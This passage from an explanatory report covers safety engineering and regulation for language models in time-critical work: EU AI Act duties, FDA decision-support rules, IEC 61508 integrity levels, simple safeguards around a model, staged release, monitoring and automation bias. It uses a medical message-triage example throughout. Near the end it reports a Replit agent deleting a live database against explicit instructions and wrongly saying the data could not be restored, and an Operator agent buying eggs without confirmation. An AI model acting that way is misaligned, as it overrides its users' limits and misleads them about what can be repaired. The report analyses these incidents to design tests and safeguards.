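| Schedules medical appointments | No |
| Shows rescuers where casualties are and how warm they are, without ranking them | Exempt |

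A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. Splitting the work between several models doesn't remove it either, because the European Commission assesses the combined system. With a language model, a small change of prompt can put a tool on the list by turning it from one that transcribes calls into one that rates them.

The message-triage service would probably be high-risk, because it picks out patients who need emergency care. If it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, it is high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products. Otherwise it comes under point 5(d).

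The duties for point 5(d) were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national assessment arrangements. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that launches a triage service in early 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, unless a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

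Three articles of the Act matter most for time-critical systems:

| Article | Main duties | In the message-triage example |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test against measures and probability thresholds set in advance | Set the limits on misses and false alarms before the test |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance on it, override it and stop it | Let a clinician relabel a message or switch the model off |
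| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an "appropriate" level, keep to it throughout the system's life, state the accuracy in the instructions, and withstand errors and faults as far as possible | Publish the miss rate, repeat the test after changes, and keep the nurses' queue as a fallback |

The developer chooses the thresholds for what counts as "appropriate", because the Act gives no numbers. For systems under point 5(d), the developer also checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

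The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the EU AI Act means. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It will publish separate guidance on how to meet the Act's duties.

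### Time-critical medical software in the United States

In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device, which would put it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

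1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that professionals and patients normally discuss.
3. It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, and so isn't exempt, even if it explains its advice well, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA bases this position on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A professional may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Urgency makes both errors more likely because it leaves less time to consider other information.

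The message-triage service closely resembles software that the FDA gives as an example of a device, which detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional. The ten emergencies a day that the service labels "routine" are also examples of the second error, because no alert prompts a clinician to look. Software that advises patients directly is a device too, though the FDA does not enforce its rules on all such products. These rules don't cover a model that rates police calls, because it isn't used for medical decisions.

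The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The 2022 version treated urgent software as failing the third condition, and the new one treats it as failing the fourth instead. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA has not changed its overall approach to urgent software and still has not explained when a decision is "time critical".

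Under a policy change, the FDA will not enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This covers a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, which counts as time-critical. A program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure also counts as time-critical. These examples suggest that the term covers much more than decisions made in seconds.

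None of this is specific to language models. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. It grades risk by how independently the software acts and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach on behalf of business.

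RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that, under the paper's approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished product as its users receive it, not the underlying model alone. This fits the evidence in earlier sections that prompts, answer formats and attached records change a model's errors. The paper does not change policy, but Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

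### How safety standards set failure targets

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It applies to safety functions, which are actions that keep a hazard under control, such as an emergency stop. Each function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
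|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The more severe an accident would be, the less often people will tolerate it, and the higher the level required. Suppose a chemical reaction would overheat once every 10 years without an emergency stop. If overheating could kill someone, the plant's owner might tolerate it once in 5,000 years. The stop may then fail at most 10/5,000 of the times it is needed, or 1 in 500, which is SIL 2. If overheating could cause only a minor injury, the owner might tolerate it once in 200 years. The stop could then fail 1 time in 20, which is SIL 1. The standard defines the levels, but the tolerable rate comes from national law, industry practice or the owner.

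Engineers can calculate the failure rate of hardware from records of similar parts. If a valve sticks on average once in 250 years and staff test it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that it is stuck when needed is therefore about 1/250 × 1/2, or 1 in 500. The sensor and the controller can fail too, so this plant would need a better valve or more frequent tests.

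Software faults are design mistakes present from the start, not the result of wear, so the standard specifies how to develop software. Developers write down every requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, and review and test that code. The methods are more demanding at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

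### How engineers prove a worst-case response time

A safety function must act in time every time, so meeting the deadline in 99% of runs is not enough. Engineers find an upper limit on how long each task can run. Analysis software can calculate this limit from the program and a model of the processor, provided every loop has a known maximum number of repetitions. Engineers can also time test runs and add a margin to the longest, but this is weaker evidence because the tests may have missed the slowest case.

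They then add the delays from other tasks on the same processor. If more important tasks can interrupt, the worst-case response time R is the smallest solution of:

R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

Here C is the task's own maximum running time. Each more important task j runs for at most Cⱼ and starts at most once every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up, so they give the number of interruptions. Suppose a temperature check takes up to 20 milliseconds, and a more important task interrupts it every 10 milliseconds for up to 2. Trying R = 20 gives 20 + 2 × 2 = 24. Trying 24 gives 20 + 3 × 2 = 26, and trying 26 gives 26 again. The check therefore always finishes within 26 milliseconds. (The full method also covers tasks that wait for shared data.)

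### What a language model cannot demonstrate

Nobody can trace a requirement such as "treat new chest pain as an emergency" to a particular part of a language model and check that it works. Developers have to rely on tests, which only support claims about messages like the ones tested. Even with ideal test cases, showing a failure rate below 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 independent cases without a failure.

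The triage model also falls far short of the standard's targets. Its 10 misses a day amount to about 0.4 dangerous failures an hour, roughly 40,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Nurses sorting the same messages would not meet that limit either, and triage services don't normally have to follow IEC 61508. But the comparison shows why a language model should not be the only thing that can stop a dangerous reaction.

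A customer of a commercial model cannot prove a worst-case response time, because other customers' requests and the provider's faults affect how long a response takes. A laboratory running a model on its own computers could limit the number of tokens and reserve the hardware for one request at a time. That could give a firm time limit, but the model might reach it before producing a usable answer.

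Adding a second copy of the model doesn't solve the problem, because both copies may fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often did, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. Two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 will both fail 1 time in 100 only if their failures are independent.

### Keeping the model behind a simpler safeguard

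Designers can still use a language model if a simpler component guarantees the safe action. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the system and a simple, well-tested one takes over when the system approaches a limit. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

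In the chemical plant, the model could choose the ingredients and adjust the cooling, while a separate sensor and controller stop the reaction at a fixed temperature. Suppose the reaction becomes dangerous at 90°C, heats up by at most 2°C a second, and takes at most 3 seconds to stop. The temperature can rise 6°C while the reaction is stopping, so the stop must begin at 84°C or below. Engineers might choose 80°C to allow for sensor error. The model may stop the reaction earlier, which at worst spoils a sample, but it must not be able to raise the limit or switch off the safeguard. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend restricting an agent's permissions like those of an untrusted account.

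The model's quality still affects safety. The earlier calculation assumed that the reaction would overheat once in 10 years. If a poor model lets it overheat once a year, a stop that fails 1 time in 500 allows an accident every 500 years on average, instead of every 5,000. Engineers therefore have to include the model's mistakes when they estimate how often the safeguard will have to act.

This design works because a thermometer can detect the danger, but no such instrument exists for patient messages. A timer can catch a late answer, but it can't tell when the model has labeled an emergency "routine". The service could let the model move messages forward in the nurses' queue but never remove any. Nurses would then eventually read every emergency, but reading 10,000 messages a day at half a minute each would take about 83 hours of their time. A hospital that can't spare those hours has to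 accept that, for some emergencies, the model's label will determine whether a nurse reads the message.

### Whether the rules should include numerical limits

None of these rules limits how often a model may change its answer when a user rewords a message, or how strongly it may lean towards acting.

Supporters of fixed limits can argue that a patient's safety should not depend on which clinic receives the message. A small clinic may have no one able to set a sensible limit, and a developer that sets its own limit has a reason to choose one its product already meets. A fixed limit would also let buyers compare products.

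However, the right limit depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A rule that allowed unneeded actions in at most 5% of cases where nothing is wrong would be far too loose for the server agent, but it would stop a hospital with enough staff from using the 95% triage setting, which is the best of the three for that hospital.

Another problem with a limit on sensitivity to wording is that the measured sensitivity depends on the test. A model that changes 2% of its labels when messages are mildly reworded may change many more when they contain typing errors. Two developers using different tests could both report 2% even if one product is much more sensitive than the other.

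Regulators should therefore standardise the tests before setting numerical limits. They could specify how to produce the rewordings and paired cases, and require developers to publish misses and false alarms separately. Each user could then set limits based on the consequences of each kind of error, much as IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels but leaves the tolerable accident rate to others. Fixed limits would make more sense within a single use, such as classifying 112 calls, where the consequences are similar across centres. Regulators could already require every system to run its fallback action whenever no usable answer arrives by the deadline.

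## Releasing in stages, monitoring and handing over to people

A service that passes its release test can still fail in use, because patients' messages, staff workloads and the model itself can change afterwards. Developers can limit the harm by gradually giving the model control over real cases and watching for declines in its performance. Both methods rely on people to review the model's answers and take over when it fails, but experiments show that people often do this poorly or slowly.

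### Four stages of release

The first stage is shadow running, in which the model labels live messages but its labels have no effect. In the message-triage example, nurses sort messages as before, without seeing the labels. This tests the model with real traffic, patient records and delays, but it can't show how clinicians respond to alerts, because nobody receives any.

A plan for the service might look like this:

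| Stage | What the model does | Evidence needed to move on | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Labels messages without effect | 15 days within the release limits for misses, false alarms and late answers | A result outside the limits means a fix and a new run |
| Advice with human approval | Suggests a label, which a nurse confirms or changes | Nurses correct at least 90% of wrong labels on invented test messages | Nurses start to accept wrong labels, or their queue keeps growing |
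| Limited automatic action | Labels 1,000 messages a day, and nurses read all those without an alert within an hour | At most 21 misses among 300 emergencies | 15 misses in a week |
| Wider use | Labels every message, and nurses check a sample | None, but the checks continue | A clear rise in misses, or a fallback that fails |

The limits for the third stage are based on the model's normal error rate. A thousand messages contain about 20 emergencies, of which the model misses about one, so a rule that allowed no misses would probably end the trial within days. The model is expected to miss 7 emergencies a week, and would reach the limit of 15 by chance in only about one week in 175. If the miss rate doubled, it would reach the limit in about 43% of weeks, and the trial would have to step back. An unforeseen kind of miss should also pause the trial, whatever the weekly count.

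The service should choose the 1,000 messages at random. If it gives the model only easy messages, the results won't apply to the rest. Nurses need more than seven hours to read the roughly 880 messages a day that don't trigger an alert, so this stage is practical only while it is small.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has two documented cases of staged oversight. Neither is time-critical, since patients can usually wait a day or more for an acne cream or a repeat prescription. In the first, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its three phases. The second system, which Nolla Health announced in October 2026, issues new prescriptions for acne. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*,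 reports the company's account of its stages.

| Physicians' role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review a sample | 5% to 10% a month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

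To move to the next stage, Nolla's system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, which gives side effects some time to appear. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure in each phase but doesn't set the results needed to pass.

These patient numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three from the section on test size shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. The agreement target is more demanding, because a system whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

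Doctronic's results from its first five months show how hard agreement can be to interpret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The company also reports a 97% figure, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so a second review can only raise the figure. The physicians worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

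Physicians also judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations to be overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could be an improvement, but reducing unnecessary escalations might increase wrong approvals. Earlier agreement rates would no longer describe the system, so the count of reviewed patients should restart after the change.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. The state said it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. An urgent service also needs an automatic way to return to an earlier stage of release, because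 officials and companies may take days to agree to do so.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does not allow Nolla's terms of service to exclude its liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

### What to monitor

After release, the triage service should monitor five things:

| What to monitor | Example of a warning sign | Possible cause |
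|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Messages become much shorter | A new phone app with a smaller text box |
| Alert rate | Alerts rise from 12% to 17% of messages | A model update or an outbreak of illness |
| Late answers | Twice as many in the evening | Congestion at the provider |
| Use of the fallback | The nurses' queue doubles | More late or unusable answers |
| Outcomes learned later | More patients reach hospital after a "routine" label | More missed emergencies |

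The first four are available within minutes, but none directly shows whether the labels are right. Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking how often people override the system. If clinicians dismiss more alerts than usual, either the model has become worse or the clinicians less attentive.

The alert rate shows how little a simple count can reveal about misses. The model normally raises 1,170 alerts for 10,000 messages, a rate of 11.7%. If messages are independent, the standard deviation of the daily number is:

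√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.117 × 0.883) ≈ 32

Three standard deviations are 96 alerts, or about one percentage point, so the daily alert rate will nearly always be between 10.7% and 12.7%. If misses double from 10 to 20 a day, alerts fall by only 10 and the rate drops to 11.6%. The rate would leave this range only if the model began to miss about half of the emergencies it normally catches.

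Averaging over a longer period helps, but far too slowly. A drop of 10 alerts a day would equal three standard deviations only after about 93 days, and by then the model would have missed about 930 extra emergencies. Over three months, the drop could also have a harmless cause, such as the end of the flu season.

The alert rate shows changes in false alarms much more clearly. If the model starts flagging 15% of harmless messages instead of 10%, it raises 490 more alerts a day, about 15 standard deviations above normal.

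Real counts often vary more than the formula predicts, because events cluster. Pan and colleagues examined how often test drivers of self-driving cars in California had to leave automatic mode. For two of the four companies, the variance of the monthly counts was two to three times what a simple random model predicts. Once they allowed for this, Waymo's apparent improvement over two years could no longer be distinguished from chance. If the variance of the triage service's alerts were also three times the formula's prediction, the normal range would widen from one percentage point either side to about 1.7. The service should therefore set its limits from its own records and compare each day with the same day of the week in the past.

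Frequent checks also produce false warnings. With a limit of three standard deviations, about 0.27% of checks give one. If the service checks five measures every hour, it makes 120 checks a day and gives a false warning about every three days. An hourly alert rate, based on about 417 messages, also varies by nearly five percentage points in either direction. Hourly checks are therefore useful for detecting outages and sudden faults, and daily or weekly checks for detecting smaller changes.

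### Finding missed emergencies

To measure misses directly, nurses have to read messages that raised no alert. There are 8,830 of these a day, including 10 emergencies, so the nurses must read about 2,650 to expect to find three. At half a minute each, that takes 22 hours.

Even then, three misses are too few to reveal a doubling reliably. If misses double, the same sample should contain about six, but samples often contain five by chance when the average is three, or four when it is six. If the service investigated whenever the nurses found seven or more, it would investigate needlessly after about 3% of audits when the miss rate had not changed, and would notice a doubling after only 39% of audits when it had.

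An audit four times as large works better. In 10,600 messages, the nurses should normally find about 12 misses, or about 24 if the miss rate has doubled. Investigating at 19 or more misses would lead to a needless investigation about 4% of the time and detect a doubling about 87% of the time. Spread over a month, the audit takes three hours of reading a day. If the miss rate doubled at the start of that month, about 300 extra misses would still occur before the audit finished.

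Nurses can find misses faster by first reading the messages the model was least sure about. Suppose 7 of the 10 daily misses are among the 1,000 messages whose estimated probability of an emergency is just below the cut-off. Reading 430 of these should uncover three misses in less than four hours. The service still needs a random sample of the other messages, because this method won't find emergencies that the model rates as very unlikely.

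The service can also search hospital records for patients who went to an emergency department within two days of a "routine" label. This takes little staff time and covers every message, but the results arrive days later. The search misses patients who went to a hospital outside the system or died at home, and it includes some whose visit was unrelated to their message.

Developers also need to know how many messages the service handled to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Ten misses in a month is 1 in 1,000 if the service handled 10,000 messages, but 1 in 30,000 if it handled 300,000. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the system version in each log entry so that developers can compare error rates before and after a change.

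### How people respond to a machine's advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured over-reliance on a machine's advice by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong on purpose. The table gives the share of X-rays that the radiologists rated correctly:

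| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

People also overlook problems that an automated aid doesn't flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, and some had a computer aid that prompted them when they needed to respond. When the aid failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly to 59% of events, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. A "routine" label could similarly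 lead a nurse to miss an emergency they would have recognised without it.

There is limited evidence on whether time pressure makes this worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach et al., 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned initially correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on wrong advice when they did follow it. They still performed better overall with the advice than without it.

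The rates in these three experiments differ too much for a developer to rely on any one of them. The triage service can measure its own rate by adding invented messages that carry wrong labels to the nurses' work. It should also have nurses label some real messages before they see the model's answer. Otherwise, high agreement may only mean that the nurses follow the model. The same doubt applies to agreement rates in Utah if physicians see the system's recommendation before they form their own.

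### How long people need to take over

People also need time to take over from an automatic system, and the best measurements of that time come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use a driving simulator in which the car drove itself and occasionally prompted them to take back control, with no emergency or time limit. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

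Drivers can react faster when a crash is imminent, so these times don't apply directly to emergencies. The times also measure only how long people took to resume control, not how long they needed to understand the situation. The range matters more to a designer than the median, because a system that allows six seconds would give many of these drivers too little time.

In message triage, the main difficulty is the number of people needed. If the model's provider has an outage, about 417 messages an hour go to the nurses. At half a minute each, reading them takes three and a half hours of work for every hour of the outage. A single nurse can read 120 an hour, so after one hour about 300 messages are waiting, and the last will wait another two and a half hours.

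The phrase list described earlier could sort the queue. At the rates assumed there, it would flag about 36 of the 417 messages, including nearly all of the roughly 8 emergencies. One nurse could read those 36 in 18 minutes. The service should rehearse this by switching the model off for a planned hour with extra staff on duty. This would show whether the phrase list still works and whether nurses who no longer sort messages every day have kept their skill.

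### When human approval protects and when it only adds delay

Approval is useful when the reviewer prevents more harm than the wait causes. Suppose 10% of the restarts that the server agent proposes are needless, and each needless restart does 50 units of harm. If an engineer stops 80% of these, approval prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 units of harm per proposed restart. If waiting for the engineer causes 0.5 units of harm each time a restart is needed, the delay adds only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 units per proposed restart.

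If the engineer approves almost everything and stops only 5% of needless restarts, approval prevents just 0.25 units of harm, less than it causes. The system would still look safer because a person had signed off on every restart. To know whether approval helps, the owner has to measure how often the engineer rejects bad proposals.

A human reviewer would be too slow for the emergency stop in the chemical plant, even if they never made a mistake. The reaction heats up by 2°C a second, and the stop has to begin by 84°C. If a person had to approve the stop and responded as quickly as the median attentive driver, the system would have to alert them at 75°C. For the slowest driver, it would have to do so at about 33°C, which could leave no room to run the reaction. Since a needless stop only spoils a sample, the equipment should stop first and let a person restart it.

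Having a person approve each alert before it is sent wouldn't help the triage service either. A clinician already reads every alert and can dismiss false ones, so a second reader would only delay the real ones. Approval would also miss the five-second deadline, because reading a message takes half a minute. During the second stage of release, the service therefore has to work to the nurses' usual time limits instead.

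Having nurses approve "routine" labels could prevent harm, because nobody else looks at those messages promptly. But it takes about 74 hours of nurses' time a day. If the nurses corrected wrong labels only as often as the very experienced radiologists did, 5 or 6 of the 10 daily misses would remain. A better use of limited staff is to have nurses read the doubtful messages soon after the model labels them, without seeing the label.

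### Two failures in live use

Rabanser and colleagues mention the Replit agent that deleted a live database, cited earlier as an example of irreversible harm. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

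The agent could do this because it had access to the live database, and the only barrier was a written instruction. Lemkin discovered the loss himself, not through an automatic monitor. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, make restoring easier and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

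A paired test could have revealed the weakness by giving the agent the same apparent database problem twice, with the user forbidding changes in only one case. Checking permissions would have been even simpler, since a tester need only try to delete a table with the agent's own access rights. Rehearsing a recovery would also have shown that the data could be restored, so nobody would have had to rely on the agent's answer.

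The other case, which Rabanser and colleagues also mention, involved OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him, and he found out only after the order had gone through. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase. The company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed and said it would improve it.

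A test in which the user asks only for prices would target this failure, but it might need many cases. If the agent skipped confirmation in 1 of 500 such tasks, a test with 100 tasks would have only an 18% chance of detecting it. Ordinary software that blocks every payment until the user presses a button would prevent the failure no matter how rare it is.

Neither agent was working to a deadline, and people could later repair the harm both did. Repairs such as restoring a backup wouldn't help a patient whose heart attack went unnoticed for a day.

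### Rolling back

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the system or an earlier stage of release. The triage service should decide in advance who can roll back, and let them do it with one action at any hour. It should keep the previous prompt, cut-off and model version ready. If the provider has retired the old model, the phrase list and the nurses have to take over.

Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with the severity of the problem, from extra logging, through pausing and human confirmation, to isolating the whole system. In urgent work, pausing can do harm. A slight rise in the alert rate on a busy evening may be chance, and switching the model off in response would send 417 messages an hour to the nurses. But if the software has started to attach the wrong patients' records, it should stop attaching records at once.

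A rollback corrects only future labels, so the service must also find the patients whose messages the faulty version mislabelled. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, about 26,500 messages will have raised no alert, and nurses would need 221 hours to read them all. The service can instead run the restored version on those messages and have nurses read any that it labels "emergency", starting with the most recent. If the fault had doubled the number of misses from 30 to 60, this should find most of the extra 30. The restored version would still miss most of the other 30, because it makes those errors even when it works normally.
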